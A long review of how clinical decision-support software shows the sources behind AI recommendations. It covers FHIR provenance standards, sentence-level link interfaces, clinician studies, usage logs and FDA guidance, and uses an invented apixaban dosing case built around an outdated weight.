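The standard requires a provenance record to include only the target and at least one identified agent, so a record can comply without any dates or sources.

The dates can also mislead. In the example, both dates are today's, although the weight is 14 months old. HL7 advises developers to use the fields in the original resource where they exist, so the date of the weight would normally be in the weight measurement. Printing the provenance record's date beside "58 kg" would make the old weight look current.

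A link to a source may also show the wrong data, because HL7 does not require every system to keep numbered versions of its data. If a nurse corrects the weight to 66 kg after the software has recommended 2.5 mg, a link without a version number could lead to the corrected weight. A clinician would then see 66 kg as the source of a dose that the software had calculated from 58 kg. HL7 also allows references that identify a source without leading to it, so the clinician may see the name of a document that she can't open.

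A link to a source may also be too broad. *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction (mXDE)*, a specification for data that software extracts from documents, uses FHIR Provenance to link the data to the source document. If that document is a long hospital report, the clinician still has to find the relevant line.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for trial use, adds a label for data that AI has produced or changed. Software can attach the label to a whole resource or to part of one, such as the conclusion of a diagnostic report. But the label covers any influence by any kind of AI, so a risk score and an LLM's paragraph about that score could carry the same label. To tell them apart, a designer would need the guide's more detailed fields, which can store the kind of technology, the model, its input and its output.

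Neither document specifies what the clinician sees. HL7 wants users to be able to tell "in some way" that AI was involved, and then to find out more. Two hospitals could store identical provenance, but one could display it beside every statement while the other hid it behind a blended paragraph.

### Published studies beside the AI's suggestion

Some earlier prototypes linked advice to published research instead of the patient's record. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), a proof of concept, argued that literature could complement risk models because clinicians find it easy to understand. Yang, Hao and Wang developed the idea in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023) by studying how clinicians check one another's suggestions.

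Researchers interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians, according to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors trust by giving advice like a colleague*. Doctors who disagreed about a patient would look up studies and consider each one's quality and how closely it matched the case. The researchers' prototype imitated this process. It listed the patient's details, history and test results on one side of the screen and the AI's suggestion on the other, followed by relevant studies with short summaries. GPT-3, an LLM now long out of date, found and summarised the studies.

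Clinicians in neurology, psychiatry and palliative care liked the evidence and preferred it to an explanation of how the AI worked. In Healio's *Q&A* (2023), lead author Qian Yang said she thought the system would help physicians weigh recommendations, but the published findings cover only clinicians' opinions, not their accuracy. She also said that emergency physicians wanted one brief summary of all the literature because they had little time to read. Such a summary could lose important details and would blend studies that the prototype kept separate.

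To catch the outdated weight in the apixaban case, a clinician would need a link to the patient's record instead.

### How click-to-inspect finds a source

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, provide such a link for every sentence of an AI-generated summary. When the clinician clicks a sentence, the original note opens beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. The software finds the match as follows:

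1. It converts the note to plain text and splits it at line breaks, bullets, dashes and wide gaps, and then into sentences. It does not expand abbreviations or correct spelling.
2. A language model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists.
3. The software compares the embedding of the summary sentence with that of every sentence in the note, using a measure called cosine similarity.
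4. It links the summary sentence to the sentence with the highest score.
5. If that score is at least 0.70, it classes the summary sentence as "verified". Otherwise the class is "unverified", but the clinician can still click through to the match.

The formula for the comparison is

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. With only two numbers in each embedding, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common.

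Parambath and colleagues chose the 0.70 threshold by reviewing results internally until they found a value that separated good matches from weak ones. They acknowledge that this was not a formal validation.

### Why a similar sentence may not support the summary

Two sentences can contradict each other and still have a high cosine similarity, which measures how alike they are. A simple method that gives each word its own number would score "She has a history of stroke" and "She has no history of stroke" at 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, because five of the six words match. "Weight today is 58 kg" and "Weight today is 66 kg" would score 0.80.

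These scores come from counting words, and all-mpnet-base-v2 would give different ones. It takes context into account, but models of this kind can still give high scores to two sentences on the same subject when one contains "no" or a different number. If the summary wrongly stated that the patient had had a stroke, the software could match that claim to the sentence that contradicts it and class the error as "verified".

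Conversely, a correct statement might fall below the threshold because the software doesn't expand abbreviations. For example, a note might contain "SOB" while the summary uses "shortness of breath".

Splitting the note can also remove context. If "Family history" is a heading and "Stroke" is on the next line, the software compares "Stroke" alone with the summary. It could then link "The patient has had a stroke" to an entry about her mother's stroke.

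In all these cases the link may still be useful, because a clinician who clicks it and reads "no history of stroke", or sees the heading "Family history" just above the highlighted word, can spot the mistake immediately. The "verified" class is riskier, because a clinician who sees it could decide not to click. Participants liked that the summary had no permanent confidence indicators, so this class was apparently not prominent in the version they used.

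The software also finds the matching sentence after the AI has written the summary. It keeps track of which note each summary sentence came from, but the highlighted line is only the closest match within that note and may not be what the AI used. Alu and Oluwadare object to systems that attach evidence to a finished answer in this way. They want the model to work only from verified passages and record each one it retrieves, though it could still misread a passage.

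### One source for each sentence

Click-to-inspect linked each summary sentence to one sentence in one note. Linking to one note was enough because each summary sentence was based on only one note. A summary sentence could combine several sentences from that note, but the interface still showed only the best match. Parambath and colleagues report that participants found a single location sufficient.

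A link to a single source would not be enough for many statements in a mixed-source recommendation. "She meets two of the three criteria for the lower dose" depends on her age, her weight and the drug's label, so a link to any one of these would leave out the others. "Her kidney function has worsened" needs links to at least two test results. "She has never had a serious bleed" is harder still to support, because no single entry can prove it and the clinician would need to know which records the software had searched.

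A single link can also hide a conflict between notes, because the software searches only the note that the summary sentence came from. If one note gives the weight as 58 kg and a later one gives 66 kg, a summary sentence based on the first will link to the first. The clinician will find that the source agrees with the summary and may not check other notes.

A better design would store a list of sources for each statement, with the role of each source. For the apixaban dose, the list would contain the age, weight and creatinine as inputs and the label as the rule. FHIR Provenance already allows several sources for one result, so the restriction comes from the interface, not the standard.

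### What 46 clinicians thought of click-to-inspect

The usability test took place between November 2023 and January 2024 with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians. In individual video calls of about 30 minutes, they used two invented charts, one about an ankle injury in an emergency department and the other covering several years of outpatient care. They could choose which statements to check, and described their thinking aloud.

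They gave the interface an average of 86.25 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 83.96 to 88.54) on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave it a 9 or 10 and six gave it a 6 or lower. Many said that finding the exact line in a note took less effort than working from a citation to the whole document. In the cost account, the interface probably lowers c, the cost of a check.

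But the test did not measure how long checks took, how accurate they were or whether participants noticed false statements. The interface could have received the same score if participants felt well informed but missed every error. The researchers had also refined the summaries beforehand using clinicians' feedback, so there may have been few mistakes to find.

The study also had no second interface for comparison, so the score can't show that sentence-level links are better than ordinary citations. All three researchers hold shares in Abstractive Health, which developed the interface, and two of them founded the company. They disclose this and say that the study can't determine whether the links help clinicians find errors.

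Participants said they wanted to check statements that were important or unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it relies on the clinician suspecting that a statement might be wrong. A weight of 58 kg is not surprising in a woman of 81, so a clinician who hadn't just seen her weighed might never click on it.

### AICare's combination of trends, variables and text

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that combines more kinds of source and also measured decisions. AICare uses a patient's record to predict the risk of death within a year for people on long-term dialysis, or of premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. Its main screen has three parts:

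- a graph of how the predicted risk has changed from visit to visit
- a list of variables with their measured values and their contributions to the prediction, each of which the clinician can add to the graph
- a written recommendation from an LLM

A separate view compares the patient's values with those of other patients. The LLM receives the model's main findings, so its agreement with the risk score is not independent evidence. AICare has no separate guideline rules, and one chief physician called its recommendations "boilerplate".

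The 16 clinicians, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics, each assessed ten anonymised cases from past patients. They used AICare for five and a static display of the same patient data for the other five, with the order varying between participants. The model's prediction was wrong in some of the cases.

| Measure | Clinicians analysed | Without AICare | With AICare | Statistically significant |
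|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 12 | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | No |
| Wrong risk assessments | 8 | 37.5% | 27.5% | No |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | Yes |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | Yes |

Clinicians found the work easier and became more confident, but the study can't show whether that confidence was justified. They got 11 of 40 assessments wrong with AICare and 15 of 40 wrong without it, a difference of four. The results also don't separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong. Participants saw each case only once, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR.

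Zhu and colleagues list five deaths among the ten cases used to measure accuracy, but the model's reported sensitivity of 66.7% and specificity of 85.7% are possible only with three deaths and seven survivors. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two sets describe different cases.

### How juniors and experts used AICare

In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, seniors inspected the evidence more actively than juniors. On average, they hovered over points on the risk graph 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved between past trends and current values 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. Seniors spent longer on each case with AICare than without it (132 seconds compared with 114), while juniors spent less time (75 seconds compared with 111). Seniors were more accurate with AICare (80% compared with 56%) and juniors less accurate (60% compared with 73%), but none of these changes in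 time or accuracy was statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts used AICare to challenge the model's logic, while juniors used it to structure their own analysis. They also warn that juniors could come to accept its output passively. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because only three juniors were in the recordings and their fall in accuracy was two more wrong answers out of 15. Hovering over a graph may also indicate confusion, since several participants called the graph messy or overwhelming when it showed many variables at once.

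It's unclear whether all three were junior. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having up to five years' experience, but only one participant from the hospital whose staff supplied the accuracy results met that definition. The group sizes would fit if the other two were the hospital's nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years' experience. In that case, the comparison would partly be between nurses and physicians.

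A chief physician who was interviewed noticed that the LLM had flagged "digestive system disease" as a risk when the patient's value for it was zero. The physician could catch the contradiction because AICare shows the values as well as the text. Zhu and colleagues had instructed the LLM to use only the evidence it received, but this didn't prevent the error. They suggest adding links from each claim in the text to the data.

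An outdated value would be harder to catch in this way, because the text and the list would agree. The graph might help by showing a gap since the last measurement. However, when preparing data for the model, Zhu and colleagues filled some gaps by carrying the last known value forward or using a typical value. If a display drew filled-in values like measured ones, a weight from 14 months ago would seem to have been measured again at every visit since. One obstetrician was sceptical about how AICare handled missing values, and a label such as "carried forward" would at least show her which values had been filled in.

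Participants gave AICare 63.9 out of 100 for usability, far below the score for click-to-inspect. The lower score doesn't show that AICare leads to worse decisions, because the two tests involved different tasks and participants, and a display that makes clinicians work harder may also make them check more.

### The apixaban case in two layouts

None of these prototypes combined a dosing rule with a patient record, a risk score and generated text. A modified version of the apixaban case can show what such a display might look like. Suppose a nurse weighed the patient today and typed "66 kg" into a note. The dosing software does not read notes, so it still uses the 58 kg in the chart.

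A blended recommendation could read:

> This 81-year-old woman has low body weight and a high bleeding risk. Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily is the appropriate dose, in line with the approved labelling. Her kidney function does not require further adjustment.

A display that kept the sources separate could show:

| Type | Statement | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Her weight is 58 kg or 66 kg. The rule gives 2.5 mg for the first and 5 mg for the second. | The two entries below |
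| Recorded | Weight 58 kg | Vital signs chart, 14 months ago |
| Read from a note by an LLM | Weight 66 kg | Nurse's note, today |
| Recorded | Age 81, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL | Date of birth; laboratory result, 3 days ago |
| Rule | 2.5 mg twice daily if at least two apply: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. Otherwise 5 mg. | US label, for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation |
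| Calculated | Bleeding risk is high. The score uses the weight of 58 kg and is not part of the dosing rule. | Risk model, today |

The two layouts give the clinician different chances of detecting a problem:

| Problem | Blended paragraph | Separate statements |
|---|---|---|
| The weight is out of date | Only if she knows the current weight and asks what "low" means | Yes, from the date and the second weight |
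| Bleeding risk is not a reason for the lower dose | Only if she remembers the label's criteria | Yes |
| The score and the rule use the same weight | No | Yes |
| The patient is taking the drug for a clot in a vein | Only if she remembers that the reduction does not apply | Yes, because the rule names its condition |
| The scales were faulty on both occasions | No | No |

The last table lists the errors the clinician has enough information to detect, but she might still miss them. Most physicians in the myeloma experiment followed the model even though its predictions and the trial results appeared in separate panels. The separate layout also takes much longer to read, and nobody has tested whether clinicians catch more errors with it than with the paragraph.

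Much of that reading is unnecessary at first. Zhu and colleagues recommend opening with a summary and revealing details on request or when the software detects something unusual. For this patient, the first screen could contain just two sentences:

> The apixaban dose depends on her weight, which is 58 kg in the chart (14 months ago) and 66 kg in a nurse's note (today). Please confirm her weight.

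The clinician can settle the question by checking one number, and can open the full table to see why it matters. If she confirms 66 kg, the software should also recalculate the bleeding score, which used the old weight.

In the original case, nobody had entered the new weight, so the software had no conflict to show. The first screen could still show her a warning that the recorded weight is 14 months old and that a gain of more than 2 kg would change the dose.

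## Interviews, surveys and accounts of everyday use

Some clinicians already use LLM assistants that, unlike these prototypes, do not show the sources of their information. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes how a senior general practitioner in Shenzhen, China, used one in his daily work for three months. He once mistook a real finding for a fabricated one because the assistant did not show where the finding came from.

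### A phrase that looked invented

The doctor, one of the two authors, heads his department and has more than thirty years' experience. The assistant was part of the hospital's office software. He understood that it ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, but neither author knows how the hospital had set it up. He consulted it in clinics and on the ward about uncertain diagnoses, drug safety and long records.

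One inpatient had a complicated illness, and test results were still coming in. The assistant ranked antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disorder that causes blood clots, as the most likely diagnosis. It ranked acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, second. The hospital's team and an outside specialist favoured myelitis, and the patient received corticosteroids.

After receiving more of the patient's records, the assistant gave a confident justification that included the phrase "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1", which means a bright area on an MRI scan at the point where the chest section of the spine meets the lower back. The doctor did not recall the phrase from the radiology reports and thought the assistant had made it up. He then searched the record and found similar wording in a neurology consultation note. The assistant had not stated the document's type or date.

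Sun and Sun don't establish whether the finding also appeared in the radiology reports. This affects how much weight the finding deserves, because a neurologist might have copied it from a formal report, read the scan independently, or noted a first impression. Blended text can make an interpretive note look as authoritative as a radiology report, so the doctor still had to judge the finding after locating it.

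### True statements that look invented and inferences that look recorded

When evidence is blended in this way, a clinician may dismiss a recorded finding as something the LLM made up, and so lose good evidence. She may also mistake an LLM's inference for something a colleague recorded, and rely on evidence that doesn't exist. Sun and Sun consider the second error more dangerous, but none of their cases shows it happening.

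Studies that rely on doctors' own notes would probably miss cases where a doctor mistakes an AI's inference for an entry in the patient's record, because the doctor has no reason to check it and so has nothing to write down. When a true statement looks false, doctors become suspicious, check it and write about it afterwards. Mistaking inferences for record entries could therefore be the more common error and still be absent from the notes.

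The suspicious phrase also made more work for him. He rechecked reports, searched notes and consulted outside specialists, and Sun and Sun describe a shift of effort from thinking about the patient to auditing the assistant. They don't report how long this took, and such a difficult case might have needed the specialists anyway. Parambath and colleagues also see the work of verification as a barrier to trust, and their click-to-inspect links are meant to reduce that work.

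In another case, a teenager had G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant described a drug as both "not recommended" and "generally safe", and its references were mostly public web pages of uneven quality. The doctor turned to drug references he trusted. He could see the conflict only because the text included both statements. If the assistant had merged them into one unqualified statement, he would have had less reason to look further.

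The assistant was often useful. When a patient felt tired after taking the antibiotic moxifloxacin, it quickly listed known side effects and suggested what to monitor. Sun and Sun call such helpful answers "common" and the two kinds of problem "occasional", but they give no counts, so readers can't tell how often evidence blending misled him.

The doctor was reporting on his own use of a single assistant. The authors chose the three cases because they were consequential and different from one another. They found no new kinds of failure in his other documented interactions, but their review could not reveal mistakes he never noticed. A less experienced doctor might not have questioned the MRI phrase, or might have dismissed it without searching.

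### What clinicians read in chat, on screens and by voice

Clinicians may also miss provenance that the software shows, because they read so little of an answer. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 US clinicians use an LLM to work through two difficult cases based on real patients. One concerned antibiotics for a lung transplant recipient with a severe penicillin allergy, and the other a kidney transplant recipient in septic shock. The researchers also showed the clinicians various designs for a recommendation screen and asked them about voice tools, but did not test any voice tools.

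| | Chat with an LLM | Recommendation screens | Voice tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What clinicians did | Worked through two cases | Reacted to mock-ups | Discussed them in interviews |
| Read or wanted to see | Drug names, doses and signs that their plan was acceptable | All the relevant factors side by side | Text they could skim, which speech does not offer |
| Trusted or liked | Facts such as doses and contraindications | Tables, cards, scores and diagrams of the reasoning | The idea of automatic note-taking |
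| Discarded or disliked | Reasons, alternatives and hedged wording | Confidence percentages and details hidden behind clicks | Notes that attributed the doctor's words to the patient |
| Acted on | Mostly a fact that confirmed an existing plan | Not tested | Not tested |

In 86% of encounters, clinicians used the chat to look up information, not to discuss the decision. In 82% they gave it plenty of detail about the patient, but in 70% they only scanned the reply. One hospital doctor described "just looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

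These percentages come from at most 24 encounters, since 12 people worked on two cases each. A researcher classified the encounters with the help of five runs of an LLM, and all five runs agreed on how the clinician had read the reply in only 71% of encounters. The small sample and the disagreement between runs make the general pattern more believable than the exact figures.

Scanning is sensible for a clinician who needs only a dose, but if she stops at "2.5 mg", she would miss a warning two sentences later that the patient's weight was recorded 14 months ago. If she is looking for confirmation of her plan, she may also miss the one sentence that contradicts it.

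Participants' reactions to numbers varied. One said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence", and others called such figures falsely precise or useless for a decision. But the design that attracted the most positive reactions gave each antibiotic a numerical match score. Perhaps clinicians liked numbers that pointed to a choice and disliked numbers that made the choice less certain. If so, they might prefer a display that hides uncertainty they need to know about.

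Clinicians engaged more critically with the LLM's advice when they first had to write a note to a specialist and the note was used as the prompt. They checked whether the LLM had understood the main problem and objected to the order of its advice. Writing the note may have made them settle their own view of the case before seeing the advice, much as the clinician-first procedure does. But the researchers introduced the note in a second phase with five new participants, who may have differed from the first seven. They also did not measure whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

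### How much explanation clinicians want beside an alert

In acute care, clinicians have even less time to read. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians from intensive care and emergency departments at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11, six of them nurses. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. This result is hard to act on because, in answering, they did not have to weigh transparency against anything else, such as time.

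In interviews, participants compared mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid for an infected patient. Seven of the 11 preferred a longer explanation with a link to the evidence, and only two wanted short text with a link. Darla and colleagues nevertheless report that clinicians considered a concise recommendation with a link ideal. One nurse did ask for a short version with studies she could open later.

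The comparison doesn't show how long an alert should be. One mock alert was short, and the other had a longer explanation and a link, so participants may have chosen the longer one for its link. The two who wanted short text with a link were apparently asking for something neither alert offered. Participants also chose during a video interview, where reading a longer text took little effort.

The link led to research on the treatment, which would help a clinician check the rule but not the patient's data. Some participants also worried about the data. A nurse said "you never know who put the original information in", and an emergency physician complained of many unreliable vital signs.

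Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Some were tired of the term, and one nurse thought seeing it on every recommendation could cause distrust. This preference is hard to reconcile with the unanimous support for transparency, because a clinician who doesn't know that a model produced the advice can't ask whether the model suits her patient.

Stated trust also depended on the question. In the survey, 75% said they would trust AI for a stable patient, compared with 44% for a critically ill one. But when five of the interviewees discussed an invented sepsis case, they were more open to AI for complex decisions, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure, than for routine first steps. The group is small, but the contrast suggests that a clinician may generally distrust AI for the sickest patients and still want its help with some decisions about them.

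### Familiar advice and unfamiliar advice

Clinicians may want reasons for advice only when it surprises them. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 general practitioners, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians in England about patients with several long-term conditions. Guidelines usually cover one condition at a time, so professionals have to weigh treatments against one another. The general practitioners discussed a fictional patient, Janet, who needed an antidepressant that would suit her other illnesses and medicines.

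Nine of the 20 said they would have more confidence in a recommendation with a clear rationale, especially if the advice was unfamiliar. One general practitioner wanted the tool to compare specific harms, such as the risk of bleeding from taking sertraline with aspirin and the risk of weight gain or higher blood pressure with an alternative. Unlike a general statement that sertraline "balances her needs", such a comparison would give him specific claims to check and discuss with Janet.

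Eleven participants would feel comfortable trusting the tool if it suggested a familiar course of action. This makes sense, because a clinician can partly check familiar advice against her own knowledge. But that check offers little protection when she and the tool are both wrong. In the CORA experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians never corrected the error in such cases.

Cooper's participants were imagining a tool they had never used, and 18 had little or no experience of AI in health care. They disagreed about whether to check its output. One general practitioner said they would not double-check it because that would defeat the tool's purpose, while a trainee said she would not trust it and would check for herself. Either might behave differently after a month of using the tool in ten-minute appointments.

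### Starting from the summary

When clinicians use a summary, it can determine what they look at next. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals in cardiac risk reduction to adjust exercise plans for six invented people, each with a year of synthetic data on physical activity, blood pressure, sleep and sitting time. Participants saw charts alone for three people and charts with LLM-generated summaries for the other three. The summaries compared the data with World Health Organization recommendations, so they combined patient data, guideline rules and generated text.

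Fifteen participants found the summaries valuable. Many read the summary first and then checked it against particular charts instead of scanning them all. This saves effort but can miss omissions. If a summary left out a rise in someone's blood pressure over the past month, a reader who checked only what the summary said might not notice it.

One participant noticed that an LLM-generated summary had assigned a stage of high blood pressure to someone whose readings did not meet the cut-offs. Pakianathan and colleagues later compared the averages and ranges in a set of summaries with the underlying data and found them mostly close. That comparison would not catch this mistake, because an LLM can report readings correctly and still put them in the wrong category. Another participant suggested linking the summary to the charts, which would have made the mistake easier to find.

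Participants rated their confidence in their plans at 4.38 out of 5 with summaries and 4.27 without. Those who trusted a summary more also tended to be more confident in the plan (correlation 0.46). Pakianathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reliance increased with trust, but they did not measure reliance. A participant could have trusted a summary because it agreed with charts she had read carefully. They also did not assess the quality of the plans, so it is unclear whether the confidence was justified.

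### What usage logs record

Researchers could use logs from deployed systems to study what clinicians do when they are not being observed. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, explored whether logs could show which alerts physicians opened and what they did next. But there are few published figures on how often clinicians using mixed-source systems open sources, override advice or report errors.

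The Duke Institute for Health Innovation developed and runs Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record and links every claim to its source data. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes its deployment across a group of hospitals, which would be a good place to collect accounts of everyday use. The study did not reassess the quality of Scout's answers or measure patients' outcomes, so we can't tell from its logs whether clinicians checked the answers that most needed checking.

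OpenEvidence is a popular service that answers clinical questions with citations. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a preprint review, found only 11 studies and concluded that adoption had outpaced research. The service often reinforced clinicians' decisions rather than changing them. It also misinterpreted accurate sources that it cited, errors a clinician would catch only by reading the source.

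Older decision support software gives some idea of how rarely doctors open the notifications they are shown. *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (2017) reports on a general practice trial in which the software showed doctors 3,848 notifications over nine months. They opened 188 (5%), agreed to follow 32 and dismissed 44. Use declined after the first month, and some doctors opened nearly all their notifications while others opened none. It is hard to tell why a notification went unopened, since the doctor may have missed it, been too busy, or already known what it would say.

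Physicians opened sources more often when their task required them to understand a record. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, they wrote summaries of complex patients using a tool with links to clinical notes. They opened 252 links in 87 test reviews, an average of 2.9 per review. The average ranged from 0.9 for one patient to 5.8 for another, so a hospital that published only an overall rate would hide this variation.

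The type of source may also affect whether people open a link. *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches* reports that users of a library's search service opened 10% of links to scholarly resources and 38% of links to UpToDate, a reference work that summarises evidence for clinicians. The service supplied over 10,000 scholarly links and only 88 to UpToDate, so people may have had too many papers to open. Either way, clinicians would probably not read most of a long list of papers shown beside a recommendation.

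Override logs are also hard to interpret. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, an LLM tool that gives clinicians at the Kenyan provider Penda green, yellow or red responses. Penda's managers tracked a "left in red" rate, based on unresolved red alerts. A high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or deliberately rejected them. Coaching and other measures reduced the rate substantially.

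Penda's review found that the red alerts were generally of high quality, so the reduction was probably an improvement. We can't conclude this from the rate alone, because it would also fall if clinicians began to follow wrong alerts, or if they turned red alerts yellow by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care.

### Why stated preferences can't fill the gap

Interviews can explain why a clinician ignores a link, but they are a poor guide to how often she catches errors, because she can't report an error she never noticed. Error reports from deployed systems have the same problem, since few reports could mean that the advice is good or that its mistakes are convincing.

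People's stated preferences about explanations may also differ from how they read them. Most of Darla's participants preferred the longer explanation in a mock alert, while most of Rahdari's scanned the LLM's replies and ignored the reasoning. The two studies involved different people and tasks, so they don't prove that clinicians misreport their habits. But a designer who had read only Darla's study might add an explanation that most clinicians in Rahdari's would have ignored.

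Even with perfect logs, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong to tell how well clinicians choose what to check. Suppose software gives 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and clinicians open the sources for 50. With that same 5% opening rate, they would check about one of the wrong recommendations if they chose at random, but might check 15 if they had a good sense of when to be suspicious.

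A low click rate isn't necessarily bad. If the display prints "58 kg, recorded 14 months ago" beside the dose, a clinician can notice that the weight is out of date without clicking. If the date were hidden behind a link, clinicians would click more but might catch fewer errors.

Some hospitals could get much better data from alerts that appear after a clinician has entered an order, because the log then contains her original order, the advice and her final order. If experts determined what should have been ordered in a random sample of these cases, researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR from ordinary practice.

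### What clinicians ask for and what changes their decisions

The experiments give little reason to expect that granting clinicians' wishes would, by itself, make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

| What clinicians ask for | A relevant experimental result |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the advice | Radiologists agreed with an LLM's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation (Spitzer and colleagues) |
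| Links to evidence | Physicians usually gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one (Chanda and colleagues) |
| A clear choice | Biased advice affected decisions when its wording was an instruction, but not when it only flagged a risk (Adam and colleagues) |
| No "AI" label | Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whether the label named an AI or a human expert (Gaube and colleagues) |

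These do not test exactly what the interviewees wanted. The general practitioner who asked for a comparison of Janet's risks wanted something more useful than a plausible paragraph about one diagnosis. But clinicians may like reasons and links partly because they make advice easier to accept, which helps only when the advice is right.

Clinicians' impressions of an AI system partly reflect how good it is. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians evaluated analyses of clinical cases, and the LLMs they perceived as more capable generally had higher scores on medical benchmarks. The relationship weakened as benchmark scores rose, perhaps because physicians struggled to tell good models from slightly better ones or didn't value what the benchmarks measured. Physicians who correctly judge a system to be good still can't tell from that impression which of its answers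 are wrong.

Clinicians' preferences conflict with the experiments most clearly over effort. Rahdari's participants disliked opening panels, and Cooper's insisted that a tool be quick, but asking clinicians for their own answer first or making them confirm a value adds a step. Putting every source on the screen wouldn't solve this, because clinicians scan long text. A short first screen like the one for the apixaban case, showing only the fact that could change the dose, would be more practical.

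What clinicians dislike still matters, because a display can't prevent errors if nobody looks at it. Suppose one design prevents 60% of dosing errors when clinicians read it, but they read it in only 5% of cases, as with the stroke notifications. If they read it equally often when the advice is wrong, it would prevent 3% of errors overall. A design that prevented only 20% of errors when they read it, but that they read half the time, would prevent 10%.

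## Regulatory requirements on showing the basis of a recommendation

US law gives developers a reason to show clinicians the basis of a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Its developer then doesn't have to meet the requirements that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets for devices, such as clearance before sale. Several of the experiments give reason to doubt the law's assumption that clinicians who can review the basis will not rely mainly on the software.

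### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on this exemption. FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a regulatory consultancy, sets out the four criteria. Software is exempt only if its developer intends it to do all of the following:

1. leave medical images, and signals or patterns from laboratory devices and monitors, to other software
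2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as entries in a patient's record or a guideline
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
4. enable the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on any of them when deciding about a patient

The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. FDA does not routinely ask for evidence that clinicians actually do it, although it notes that some developers may need usability tests.

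Software that analyses X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin fails the first criterion, so it is a device even if it clearly shows the basis for its recommendations. The apixaban software from the invented case would be more likely to be exempt, because it uses recorded values and a drug label, and FDA's examples of exempt functions include recommendations on a prescription drug that match the drug's current approved label. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but as a device under FDA oversight.

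### What FDA asks developers to disclose

FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure to meet the fourth criterion. The recommendations are not binding, and developers may find another way to make independent review possible.

| What FDA recommends | Where it can appear | Apixaban example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | Software or labelling | Dosing advice for clinicians treating nonvalvular atrial fibrillation |
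| Required inputs, how to obtain them, and the data quality needed | Software or labelling | Age, weight and creatinine, perhaps with a limit on how old the weight can be |
| How the developer built and tested the algorithm, with which data and results | Software or labelling | The source of the dosing rule, and the studies behind the bleeding score |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values | Software output | Weight 58 kg, which meets one criterion for the lower dose |

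Labelling can be a manual that a clinician never opens during a consultation. Only the last row has to appear with the recommendation itself.

Even that row might not show that the weight is outdated. A value of 58 kg is not missing, corrupted or unexpected, so a developer could print it without a date and still follow the list closely. But in one of FDA's worked examples, software that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their daily step counts shows clinicians the date of the measurement as well as its value. A developer who copied this example would also show the date of the weight.

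FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. A short first screen where the clinician confirms the patient's weight would fit this advice.

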